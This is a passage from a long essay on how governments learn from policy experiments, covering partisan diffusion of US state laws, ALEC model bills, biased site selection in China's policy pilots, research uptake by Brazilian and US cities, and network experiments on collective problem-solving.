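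Their strongest evidence comes from the 118 times between 1990 and 2020 that a state moved from divided government to control by one party. In the four years after a change, the yearly chance of adopting a law associated with the new governing party rose by about two percentage points relative to laws associated with its opponents. That is a large effect when the typical chance is around 5%. Laws with no party association did not become more likely, so these governments were not just passing more laws of every kind. The 141 changes between 1950 and 1989 had no such effect. DellaVigna and Kim interpret this result as causal, but decline to interpret the weights in the table that way.

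Laws also spread faster now. Of the laws first passed since 2000, 37% had reached between 11 and 20 states after ten years, up from less than a quarter in earlier decades. The share that reached more than 20 states did not change significantly. Laws with support from both parties are more likely to reach that many, so the faster spread seems to be mostly among states aligned with the same party. It also gives other states less time to see the results of early trials before they decide.

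Republican officials may still learn from other Republicans which policies work, much as officials once learned from neighboring states. DellaVigna and Kim could not test this for most laws, because nobody knows how effective they were. In the small group for which economists had estimates, party control mattered about equally for the spread of policies that worked (a weight of 0.59 since 2000) and policies with no, bad or mixed effects (0.62). This similarity is discouraging, but the estimates come from papers written between 2012 and 2021, and states had introduced half of these policies by 1994, so many legislators voted before the evidence existed.

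### Evidence that results matter

A better test of learning would measure how well each policy worked as well as when it was adopted. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, measured success in the Children's Health Insurance Program, which states run with federal money to insure children in low-income families. States kept adjusting their programmes between 1998 and 2001, and Volden compared them in pairs, year by year, to see whether one state had changed its programme to resemble the other's. States with successful policies were more likely to be copied than states with failing ones. Success mattered more when the change would cut the programme's cost, and when a legislature rather than an administrative agency made the change.

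The 2008 criticism, which Volden helped write, seems to apply to this study too. A state might discover for itself that a design works, and by adopting it come to resemble the states where it was already working. Still, the finding is much harder to explain away than a list of adoption dates. Gilardi counted it among the promising exceptions in a field with little firm evidence of learning.

Volden later asked whether states learn from failure. He couldn't use the database behind the 602 laws because it leaves out repeals, which are rare. Instead, he studied the period after the 1996 welfare reforms, when states tried many ways of moving people on welfare into work and dropped some of them. The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures* describes how he again compared pairs of states, choosing those with similar welfare-to-work policies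 between 1997 and 2002. A state was more likely to abandon its policy if the other state's had already failed, judged by measures such as how many recipients found jobs.

But this happened only in states with highly professional legislatures, where members earned nearly $100,000 a year. States with citizen legislatures, whose members earned less than $10,000, did not benefit. Ideology also mattered. Conservative states did not abandon a policy at a significant rate when it failed in liberal states.

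Some of these states may have dropped a policy because it was also failing at home, in which case they learned from their own experience. The result for ideology is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, since a failure at home should matter just as much whatever the other state's politics. But states with similar politics may have written similar rules that failed for similar reasons, so the result isn't decisive.

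Abortion is a harder test of whether states learn from one another, because policy evaluations change few people's minds about it. *Substantive and Political Learning among the US States* (2022) compared two kinds of abortion restriction that states passed between 1993 and 2016. Targeted regulation of abortion providers has practical effects because it puts requirements on the clinics and doctors who perform abortions. The other kind is more symbolic. States learned from one another about the substance of the practical laws. With the symbolic laws, they seem to have learned mainly political lessons, and those lessons differed between supporters and opponents of the laws.

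As with the Medicaid work requirement, people, including researchers, can agree on what a law did and still disagree about whether it succeeded. One of the papers that DellaVigna and Kim used found that laws requiring parental consent lowered abortion rates among teenagers and treated this as a likely harm, though many supporters would call it the purpose of those laws.

Some researchers have surveyed officials directly, because statistics on adoption can't show what an official was thinking. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports two experiments within national surveys of American municipal officials. The officials read about another city's policy on zoning or home foreclosures and could choose to learn more. Those ideologically inclined against the policy were less willing to do so. But emphasizing that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted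 it elsewhere, could overcome their reluctance.

People sometimes give partisan answers in surveys just to support their side. Pereira (2021), in *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, avoided this by observing officials who didn't know they were in a study. In February 2018 an advocacy group emailed 18,741 city and county officials about a programme that certifies local governments for including immigrants. The email carried an endorsement from Salt Lake County. Because both parties there had backed the programme, Pereira could truthfully tell some officials that Republicans there supported it, others that Democrats did, and others that both did.

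Among officials who opened the email, 38.3% clicked on a link. Those who saw an endorsement from the other party were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click than those who saw one from their own. The policy and the county were the same in every email, so similar local conditions can't explain the gap. An endorsement from both parties drew no more clicks than one from the other party alone, even in closely contested areas, where a moderate policy should help win votes. Pereira thinks this looks more like party loyalty than a sensible guess about what the policy contains.

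The effect is real but modest. Most of the interest remained when the opposing party endorsed the policy, and Democrats accounted for most of the difference. Clicking on a link is also very different from passing a law, and these were local officials, who face less party pressure than state legislators do. Party bias of this size among individual officials probably doesn't explain the much sharper partisan pattern in state laws, so something else is probably organizing that pattern.

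### Who designs the experiments

In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2021), Tyler and Gerken argue that the real laboratories are now national networks of interest groups, activists and donors. These networks do most of the work needed to pass a new policy, give politicians reasons to support it, and enlist federal power where it helps. State officials have too little time and money to do this themselves, and they have strong reasons to let another state go first.

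The clearest example is the American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, founded in 1973. According to *Why U.S. Conservatives Shape Legislation across the Fifty States*, legislators and businesses pay to join it and sit together on task forces that draft model bills, such as ones to lower taxes or weaken unions. ALEC then promotes the bills and helps legislators adapt them to their states. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used plagiarism-detection software to look for the wording of ALEC's model bills in state legislation. Crooked Timber's *The Lavatories of Democracy* (2019) reports that he and his helpers found it in about 10,000 bills, about 1,500 of which became law.

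Iowa shows how national groups can work together to spread a law. Republicans won full control of the state government in the 2016 elections, for the first time in nearly two decades. One of their first acts was to change the law on public-sector unions, with a bill that drew heavily on an ALEC proposal. An allied network of think tanks published briefs in its favour, and another national group sent out mailers and pressed legislators to pledge their support. A table of adoption dates would leave out these groups' role and show only that Iowa, like other Republican states before it, had passed such a law.

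Researchers who use such tables can easily mistake the influence of an outside group for borrowing between states. If a group takes the same bill to six states in turn, the sixth appears to be following the first five, even if nobody there has looked at their laws. LSE (2015), in an article on model legislation, notes that most diffusion studies consider only borrowing between states, and that finding the influence of outside organizations requires comparing the texts of laws with the model bills. DellaVigna and Kim had no texts to compare, so they list lobbyists, party rules and groups such as ALEC as possible causes of the partisan pattern and leave the question open.

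Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (2014) found that legislators rely on ALEC's bills most when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathize with business. This fits well with Volden's finding that legislatures with few resources don't learn from other states' failed welfare policies. Better-paid legislators with more staff might learn more from failures elsewhere and rely less on bills written by others.

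Tyler and Gerken's argument is strongest as an explanation of why states experiment at all when they could wait for others to go first. A national group that wants a policy everywhere has good reason to pay for the first trial, because success in one state helps it win in the next. The group also spares each legislature the work of drafting the law.

The argument is weaker as a claim that state officials hardly matter. Matching text shows where the words came from, but a legislature might have passed something similar without the model bill. States also adjusted their children's insurance programmes in response to results. *Policy and political learning* describes how early adopters of medical marijuana laws revised their own programmes as the industry changed. It warns that statistics can't prove that learning took place, so it follows a single policy closely.

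Central drafting is neither new nor always partisan. The database that supplied most of DellaVigna and Kim's sample contains more than 700 laws, 187 of which came from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts nonpartisan laws for the states to adopt in common. One of these, on transferring property to children, spread in no particular pattern. States often adopt a uniform law to match other states, so counting each adoption as an experiment overstates how much states experiment.

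Differences between states therefore survive, and on partisan issues they may even be growing. But when a group promotes one bill in twenty states, the result is closer to one experiment repeated twenty times than to twenty separate ideas. Repetition is useful for showing whether a policy works under different conditions, but if the design has a flaw, every state that adopts it will have the same flaw. A bill written for national use may also ignore what people in a particular state know about its circumstances, and that local knowledge was one of the main reasons for letting states decide.

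Partisan adoption also makes a law's results harder to judge. If only Republican states pass a law, comparing them with the rest also means comparing Republican states with Democratic ones, which differ in many other ways. Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same states before and after the change, but they still have to assume that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the law. The original Medicaid programme was easier to study in this respect, because when a state joined had so little to do with how it voted.

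## What governments do with planned trials

A government that plans a trial can run it in places that resemble the rest of the country, which avoids the problem that partisan adoption creates. It can also decide beforehand how it will judge the result. China has run hundreds of trials this way since 1980, in one of the largest programmes of its kind. Researchers in Brazil and the United States have looked more closely at what officials do once they have a result.

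### Experimentation under hierarchy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave the Chinese method its usual name. His *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) describes how the central government encourages local initiative but keeps ultimate control. A local government tries a policy with Beijing's approval, and Beijing decides whether the rest of the country will follow. An American state, by contrast, can usually try a new law without asking Washington, and other states decide for themselves whether to copy it.

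The Communist Party began working this way in the 1940s because it was too weak to carry out land reform in all its territory at once. It went region by region and adapted the policy along the way. In the 1980s and 1990s, Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, two leaders of the economic reforms, made trials a standard step before national adoption. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) describes the usual path.

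1. A central ministry publishes guidelines for a trial. It assigns sites or invites local governments to volunteer, and usually picks provinces, which then pick cities or counties.
2. Each site, called an experimentation point, publishes its own plan for carrying out the policy.
3. The ministry may add more sites in later waves.
4. If the ministry considers the trial a success, it holds up some sites as models and eventually makes the policy national. Officials call this going "from point to surface". If the trial disappoints, the ministry rarely cancels it, and it just stops spreading.

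For example, five cities and two provinces began testing carbon emissions trading in 2011, and it became national policy ten years later. Fourteen provinces tried agricultural catastrophe insurance in two waves starting in 2017, but the policy did not expand further. A few areas, such as the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone, have tested bundles of policies.

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 Chinese government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy trials started by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 54% of the finished trials led to a national policy. The government had considered every policy it tested to be fairly promising, so the trials stopped many that it might otherwise have adopted everywhere. Strumpf's model, in which a central government must use one policy for the whole country, doesn't describe China.

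China's central government has contributed more by permitting, selecting and spreading policies than by inventing them. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2024) disputes that a powerful central government designed China's reforms, because many began with farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials. It found that changes from below were associated with faster productivity growth, and changes from above with faster capital accumulation. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents issued between 2004 and 2020, and found that roughly 80% of new policy ideas first appeared at the local level. Nearly a quarter of those later became national pilots or directives.

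Chinese trials have also served purposes other than learning what works. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, officials tried a series of schemes for reorganizing state-owned enterprises that left their privileged position intact. Heilmann accepts that this may have been wasteful in narrow economic terms. But it gave managers and officials practice with new ways of doing business, and it weakened ideological opposition to the larger reforms that followed the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization. Zhu and Wang, in *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public*, argue that trials can also help build public agreement on controversial policies.

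A government that runs a trial to win people over has little reason to pick places where the policy might fail. It may also learn only what its officials want to know. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), Heilmann concluded that trials worked well in parts of the economy where the political elite could benefit from supporting private and international business. They largely failed to improve the provision of social goods, which he thought would need both public pressure and strict enforcement by the central government.

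### Rich sites, extra money and luck

The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the important trials, says sites should be fairly representative of the country. To check this, Wang and Yang compared income per person in each trial's sites with that in places that did not take part, using figures from the year before the trial. The sites were richer in 80.7% of trials, and in about half of all trials the gap was statistically significant at the 10% level.

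The choice of sites was about as skewed toward rich places for simple policies as for complicated ones, which suggests that the need for a capable local government may not explain the skew. The skew was greater when the ministry had set no timetable for national adoption, and so presumably had more to learn. This weakens another innocent explanation, that ministries choose rich places to showcase policies they have already decided to adopt.

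Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to politics. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, while a failed trial brought no such advantage. Cities took part in more trials when their leaders had better prospects of promotion, and such leaders are more common in rich places. Ministries also assigned about 29% more trials to a province after somebody who had worked there became minister.

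Cai and Treisman's model doesn't predict this. In it, the central government imposes trials on districts whose votes it doesn't need, whereas Chinese officials often have good reason to want a trial. The government did tend to avoid cities with recent protests, which is understandable for one that worries about unrest. But this steers trials away from places where a policy might meet resistance, which is one of the things a trial should reveal.

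Once a trial began, local governments spent about 5% more on the relevant policy area, and the increase was greater where the leader had more to gain from promotion. The extra spending was not dishonest, and it may have benefited residents of the trial sites. But the trials measured the combined effect of the policy and the extra money, and the places that received the policy when it went national did not raise their spending in the same way.

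Luck also influenced which policies the central government adopted. Chinese counties earn revenue by converting farmland to other uses. How much they earn depends partly on terrain, which limits how much land they can develop, and on national interest rates, which affect demand. Neither has anything to do with whether a tested policy works, yet if these factors doubled a trial county's land revenue in a given year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. That increase is small, since about half of policies go national anyway, but luck should have had no effect. A change of local leader during a trial also made national adoption more likely, especially if the new leader had better promotion prospects than the old one.

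A made-up example shows how these biases add up. A country has 100 districts, 30 rich and 70 poor. A new policy raises annual growth by 2 percentage points in rich districts and lowers it by 1 point in poor ones. The ministry tries it in ten districts, eight of them rich. Extra spending at each site adds 0.5 points to growth, and three of the ten happen to have a land boom that adds 1 point.

| Situation | Average change in growth, in percentage points |
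|---|---|
| The policy in all 100 districts | −0.1 |
| The policy in the ten trial districts | +1.4 |
| The same, with the extra spending | +1.9 |
| The same, with the land boom as well | +2.2 |

The ministry sees a large success and adopts a policy that slightly reduces the country's growth. It could correct for the rich sites by analyzing rich and poor districts separately, although two poor districts are too few for a reliable estimate. Doing so would not correct for the extra spending, because every site spent more. Land booms would matter less in a trial with hundreds of sites. But a ministry that compares many small trials and adopts the policies with the best results will tend to pick the lucky ones. Connecticut's governor made a similar mistake about his speeding crackdown.

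China ran a real trial much like this example. From the early 2000s, some provinces began dealing with their counties directly instead of through city governments, which gave the counties more control over their finances. The first counties were much richer than the rest, and later waves reached poorer ones. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped the economies of richer counties and harmed those of poorer ones. Poor counties that joined early did about as badly as those that joined late, so the timing doesn't explain the difference. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide.

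The reform never went national, so the government avoided the mistake in this case. But avoiding it took more than ten waves of trials in over 1,200 counties. A trial that ended after two years, close to the Chinese average of 2.25, would probably have looked like a clear success.

Among policies that went national, the effect on economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites than it had been in them. Some of this drop would occur even with perfectly chosen sites, because governments adopt policies whose trials went well, and some trials go well by luck. Economic growth is also an odd way to judge a policy such as carbon trading. More worryingly, places that resembled the trial sites gained more from the national policies than places that did not. If most trials take place in rich areas, a country may gradually end up with policies that suit those areas.

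Wang and Yang (2025), the journal version of *Policy Experimentation in China*, reaches the same three conclusions: trials were held in favourable sites, they involved effort that could not be repeated, and the central government did not fully allow for either. The study did not try to estimate whether China would have done better without trials. It also covers only trials that the central government endorsed, so it leaves out local ideas that were dropped earlier.

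The problem also occurs outside China. Wang and Yang cite research that found a similar bias in the choice of sites for the Opower energy conservation programmes. They also cite a study that found little such bias in microcredit and cash transfer trials run by two research organizations, so good site selection is possible.

AI could help a ministry find typical trial sites or notice a land boom in a county's accounts. But the National Development and Reform Commission already knew, and had said, that sites should be representative. Much of the difficulty was that ministers and local leaders stood to gain from a favourable result, so better analysis would help only if a superior wanted to hear it.

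### When the centre stops rewarding new ideas

The number of new trials reached 76 in 2013 and had fallen by almost half by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute part of the decline to ministries that took direct control of their local offices, which made it harder for local governments to vary what those offices did.

The incentives for local officials changed too. Before 2013, according to Luo and colleagues, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average had about an 8% better chance of promotion. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one. The share of local policies that came from the top rose by about 30%, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann’s “Experimentation Under Hierarchy”*, describe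 a newer procedure for industrial policy, in which a central document sets the direction and local governments then write their own policies and report back.

A central government can spread a good policy without waiting for rival officials to copy it. Chinese officials of similar age and background compete for the same promotions, and Luo and colleagues found that cities led by such rivals were less likely to learn from each other. In their example, Shanghai auctions car licence plates, while Beijing chose a lottery. Officials also promote the policies they created. When the politician who created a policy leaves, the rate at which other places adopt it falls by about 40%, which suggests that some policies spread more because of their sponsor's efforts than because of their results.

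But central orders can also spread a policy to places it doesn't suit. They led provinces with little wind to build wind farms that could not pay for themselves. Top-down industrial policies matched local industry and investment 18 to 22% less well than other policies did, which cost an estimated ¥400 billion in lost output. Luo and colleagues calculate that the economic costs of the change outweighed the benefits by more than four to one. Their calculation is about industrial policy and leaves out any political or strategic goals Beijing had.

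A strong central government can therefore produce a lot of variety, but the variety depends on what it rewards. Beijing could overrule local governments both before and after 2013.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

Beijing ran and judged its own trials, so it is hard to tell whether officials misunderstood the evidence or had reasons to ignore it. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) separated these possibilities by giving officials research by other people, in two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors have wide powers over local policy, so a mayor convinced by a study can often act on it.

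In one experiment, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, predicted how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a controlled trial from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole. Each official had 100 tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States and could trade some of them for the result. They offered an average of 45 tickets, worth about $36, and offered 9% more for the result of a large trial than for a small one.

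The officials who saw a result revised their predictions roughly as follows:

new prediction = 0.68 × old prediction + 0.32 × result of the trial

Predictions and results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. An extra year of high school in Brazil raises scores by about 0.2. An official who expected 0.4 and learned that a trial had found 0.1 would, on average, then expect about 0.3. Officials gave more weight to large trials, as they should. About 28% did not change their predictions, but this may include some whose views shifted slightly, because they could answer only in steps of 0.1.

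The officials gave less attention to where a trial took place. On average they expected these programmes to work better in rich countries, but they did not pay more for results from Jamaica or Colombia than for American ones, or give them more weight. Beijing similarly failed to allow for rich trial sites, but in this experiment nobody's promotion depended on the answer. Some officials may have adjusted privately for the difference between countries, so the experiment doesn't prove that they overlooked it.

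The other experiment tested whether research changes what governments do. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session. A presenter described controlled trials showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment in several countries. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their government was sending such letters. Attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% in municipalities whose mayors were not invited. Being invited raised the chance by roughly four points, since most invited mayors did not attend.

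Something other than the evidence in the session may have persuaded the mayors. The session may have given some of them the idea of sending reminders, or made them think harder about taxes. The second explanation is less likely, because attendance had no effect on the use of financial incentives for paying tax, another common policy. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. If so, a trusted adviser could probably have persuaded some of the mayors to adopt a policy that didn't work.

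### Why American cities dropped policies that worked

Officials should find it easier to act on the result of a sound trial just run in their own city than on research from abroad. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 such trials, which 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version.

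These trials faced few of the obstacles that a new law would. The changes were cheap, city staff helped design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before starting. In 78% of trials, at least one new version did better than the comparison group, and on average the new versions raised the city's target outcome from 15% to about 17%. But the researchers contacted every department over the year from March 2021 and found that cities had gone on to use a tested version in only 27% of cases.

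| | Adopted | | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statistically significant gain | 25% | Statistically significant gain | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% | Largest third of effects | 38% |
| Smaller cities | 22% | Larger cities | 32% |
| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% | Contact still worked there | 33% |
| Message created for the trial | 12% | Message the city already sent | 67% |

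The size of the effect may have mattered, but with only 73 trials, the difference between 17% and 38% could be due to chance. The difference between new and existing messages is much too large to be due to chance. A group of 118 forecasters, mostly researchers, government workers and staff of similar units, underestimated it, predicting a gap of 11 percentage points when the real one was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organizational inertia. A department that already sends a letter every year has staff, a budget and a date for sending it, so adopting the better version only means changing the text. If the department created the letter for the trial, somebody has to decide to send it again and arrange it. Usually nobody did, and the departments that failed to adopt a new message sent no message at all.

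Other explanations fit less well. The gap was similar for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage can't account for it. It was also just as wide between trials within the same city, so it can't be that well-run cities both send more letters and adopt more results. But the departments that already had a letter weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in some way the researchers couldn't measure.

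Trial results did help the cities choose which version of a letter to send, but they had much less influence on whether the cities sent one at all. In six trials with several new versions, the city adopted one of them, and in five of the six it chose the one that had worked best.

If the cities had adopted every version that worked, they would have improved their outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Because of inertia, they gained only about 0.9. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, they often said that their leaders should make it a priority. They considered stronger evidence and simple reminders the least useful.

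The Brazilian and American results conflict less than they seem to. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about research with mayors who didn't, and found that the information increased use of the letters by 10 points, which still left most municipalities without them. In the American cities, every department received a report on its own trial, and staff who mentioned the results years later nearly always remembered them correctly, so differences between those departments depended mostly on something other than information.

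The mayors may also have had an advantage over city staff, because a mayor who likes an idea can make it a priority. Routines seem to have mattered in Brazil too. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they found that the session had a larger effect on cities that already sent some communication to taxpayers, though they note that another model could also explain this. Information seems to help most when a policy is cheap and simple and can be added to something the government already does routinely. A pension reform or a new kind of school has none of these advantages, so a sound trial of one could easily have less influence than the American letters did.

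The Brazilian session reached a few hundred mayors, but AI could give every mayor a summary of the research at very little cost. The American results suggest that this would improve existing practices more than it would prompt new ones. An AI system that also wrote, scheduled and sent the letters could supply the missing routine, and might raise adoption much more. But a city that automates a letter may keep sending it for years after it has stopped working, because stopping would then require a decision.

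## How much separation and rivalry between groups discovery needs

A city can reword a letter without changing the rest of its government. Larger arrangements are harder to change one piece at a time, because the pieces depend on one another. Denmark lets firms dismiss workers fairly easily, but it also pays generous unemployment benefits and spends heavily on retraining. A country that copied only the easy dismissals would give its workers the insecurity without the support, and might wrongly conclude that the Danish approach doesn't work.

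Studies of single policies tend to miss that whole societies differ in many linked ways. To learn from these differences, societies need enough separation to develop different packages and enough contact to notice which ones work. They may also need some rivalry, so that a society with a bad package is under pressure to change it. The evidence on how much of each societies need comes mostly from laboratory groups of a few people and from the history of whole continents, with little in between.

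### How fast copying can end a search

Researchers often picture a problem as a landscape in which each point is a possible solution and its height is how well that solution works. An easy problem has one peak, which anyone can reach by walking uphill. A hard problem has many peaks of different heights, so someone who only walks uphill may get stuck on a low one.

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulates groups of agents searching a landscape with many peaks. Each agent holds one solution, a string of zeros and ones, and follows the same steps each round.

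1. It looks at the solutions of its contacts.
2. If the best of these scores higher than its own, it copies that solution.
3. If not, it changes one digit of its own solution and keeps the change if the score improves.

Groups in which every agent could see all the others improved faster at first, but groups in which agents saw only their near neighbours found better solutions in the long run. In a fully connected group, a fairly good solution spreads so quickly that everyone stops their own search, including agents who were a step or two from something better.

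A small example with invented scores shows how this happens. Suppose a package of labour policies has three parts that work well only together.

| Parts of the package in place | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| One | 3 |
| Two | 5 |
| All three | 10 |

Five countries follow Lazer and Friedman's steps. One has none of the parts and scores 6, and the other four have two parts each and score 5. If all five watch one another, the four copy the first country in the opening round, and all five then score 6. They stay at 6 permanently because adding any one part lowers the score to 3.

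Suppose instead that the countries are in a line, with the one that scores 6 at one end, and each watches only its neighbors. The system that scores 6 then spreads by one country per round, which gives the others time to experiment. A country with two parts that changes one thing at random has a one-in-three chance of adding the missing part. The countries get six such tries between them before the system that scores 6 reaches the far end, so the chance that at least one finds the full package is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. The full package then spreads back along the line. These countries are no more inventive than the ones that all watched each other, but they learn about the 6 later.

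In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested the idea on 144 students in Montpellier. The students played a computer game in which they mixed ingredients, three at a time, to make a remedy for a virus. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these each unlocked a new ingredient, which opened a path of further discoveries (path A or path B). After the third discovery on either path, a player could advance only by combining it with the third discovery on the other.

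The students worked in groups of six and had 72 turns each. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures and scores after every turn. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only what their partner did. After that, individual players took turns visiting another pair, for three turns each, and then returned to their partner.

| Groups that made the third discovery on | Fully connected | Partly connected |
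|---|---|---|
| Path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both paths | 0% | 58.3% |

There were 12 groups of each kind, so 58.3% is seven groups, and all seven later combined the two paths. The fully connected groups had done better in the early turns. But their players adopted a newly discovered ingredient within two turns in almost 70% of cases, so the whole group soon followed whichever path had produced the first success. On average, these groups made their best remedy after only 35 turns.

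Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but converged on one after the visits began.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that only a combination of both paths could win, so it shows that separation can help but not how often it helps with real problems. The game also made copying effortless, whereas small isolated groups in real life tend to lose skills, so Derex and Boyd expect too much separation to do harm as well. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, may be close to a useful middle level of separation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that they use 32 medicinal plants, though no one in the study knew all of them. Different camps hold different parts of this knowledge and occasionally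 exchange it.

Separation also helps only if groups make discoveries faster than the discoveries spread. When new ideas come slowly, even loosely linked groups all adopt the first one before anybody finds a second. AI could speed up both invention and copying. If it speeds up copying more, groups that are separate enough today may no longer be.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran a more realistic test with 180 people trained in statistics. In each of eight contests, two groups received the same data and had to choose which of 14 variables to include in a predictive model, for example of a large company's weekly sales. There were 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, participants added a variable, removed one, or copied somebody else's model. Members of one group saw their group's top four models, while members of the other saw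 the models of four fixed neighbours.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the groups with fixed neighbours. By the end, the fixed-neighbour groups had won all eight contests, and their best models were 20% better on average. In four contests they found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. Members of both kinds of group experimented equally often, but the experiments in the fixed-neighbour groups covered a wider range because the members had not all moved to the same starting point.

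The contest's rules made it hard to leave a low peak, because the software put participants back on the old model whenever an experiment scored worse. Nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach something better. Real governments can in principle accept such a loss, but one that faces an election before its reform shows benefits, like the mayor in Cai and Treisman's example, may be in much the same position as Brackbill and Centola's participants.

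### When constant contact helps

Sparse networks have an advantage mainly when the problem is hard. On a landscape with a single peak, nobody can get stuck, so the group that spreads good solutions fastest gets there first. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review several decades of this research and conclude that dense networks do best on smooth problems, while sparser ones do better as the number of peaks grows. They caution against any general recipe for connecting a group. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026), a simulation study, adds that dense links help with tasks that depend on pooling information. Kollman and colleagues' work on parallel search suggests, though, that the advantage of separation may shrink again on the very hardest problems.

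*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), a well-known experiment, complicates the case for separation. People searched a map with many peaks for the spot that paid most, and the well-connected groups did better.

Derex and Boyd attribute the result to the kind of map. Players could jump to any spot in a single move, so a group on a mediocre peak could still leave it. In the remedy game, a player who left path A for path B had to start again from low scores. If they are right, the difficulty that matters is how much a group loses by abandoning what it already has. For large institutions, the loss is usually great. A country can't jump to another pension system when its citizens have paid into the current one for forty years.

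In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) offer a different explanation, that people in the experiment didn't copy the way Lazer and Friedman's agents did. They simulated groups of 100 agents in ten different networks. Sparse networks did better when agents looked at three contacts and considered the best solution among them, but well-connected networks did better on the same problem when agents considered the most common solution instead. Mason and Watts's participants did tend to copy solutions that two or three of their contacts shared.

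Following the majority preserves more variety than following the best because agents in both versions switched only if the new solution beat their own. The most common solution often did not, so agents who followed the majority went back to experimenting more often. American states that follow their party's lead seem to adopt policies without checking whether they are better than their own, so their conformity would not bring the benefit that Barkoczi and Galesic found.

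The effect of contact also depends on what people use it for. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate*, simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. Agents could copy their best neighbour's solution, or collaborate by keeping their own and having neighbours look for improvements to it. Agents connected in a line did better than a fully connected group when they mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. The best solution found by groups that only copied was worse than the best found by the same agents working alone, though copying raised the average by spreading the group's best solution to everyone.

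For governments, collaborating would mean helping a neighbour improve its existing pension system instead of giving it a copy of their own. A government could use an AI adviser for either approach, to find the most successful policy elsewhere or to look for ways to improve the one it has. Akçakır and colleagues found that well-connected groups can get the benefits of both if they collaborate first and copy later. Hemmatian and colleagues cite evidence that a network that starts sparse and gradually becomes denser can outperform any fixed network. Callander and Harstad's late harmonization follows much the same sequence.

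The game of Go offers an unusually long record from outside the laboratory. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games played by professionals and other high-level players between 1600 and 2024. Opening moves became more varied as the number of players grew, up to a point, and then less varied. The recent decline happened as many small circles of players, who mostly faced each other, merged into a few large ones. Variety had also fallen during the Cold War, which overlaps with the decades when professional players' decisions barely improved. This overlap suggests that less variety may slow discovery, but many other things about Go changed in the same years. AI programs had only a modest and brief effect on which openings people played.

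Separation can leave some people worse off even when it leads to better discoveries. As *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* points out, restricting the flow of information lets some parts of a network pull ahead of others. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulations, the worst-placed agent did worse as copying became rarer. A student in an unlucky pair in Montpellier lost a few euros, but people in a society with bad institutions may live under them for decades while better ones exist elsewhere.

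### Europe's divisions

The boldest argument for separation and rivalry is about Europe. After the western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, no ruler again controlled most of the continent. China also broke up after the Han dynasty fell, but the Sui and then the Tang rebuilt an imperial state there, as *Reason* notes in a review of Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome*. Scheidel argues that this difference eventually made modern economic growth possible.

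In this account, division helped partly because people with unwelcome ideas could leave. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Huguenots took their skills and savings to places such as England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic. A Cato Institute review quotes Scheidel on these "exit options" for dissidents and capital, and adds that merchants who could choose between routes forced rulers to lower their tolls.

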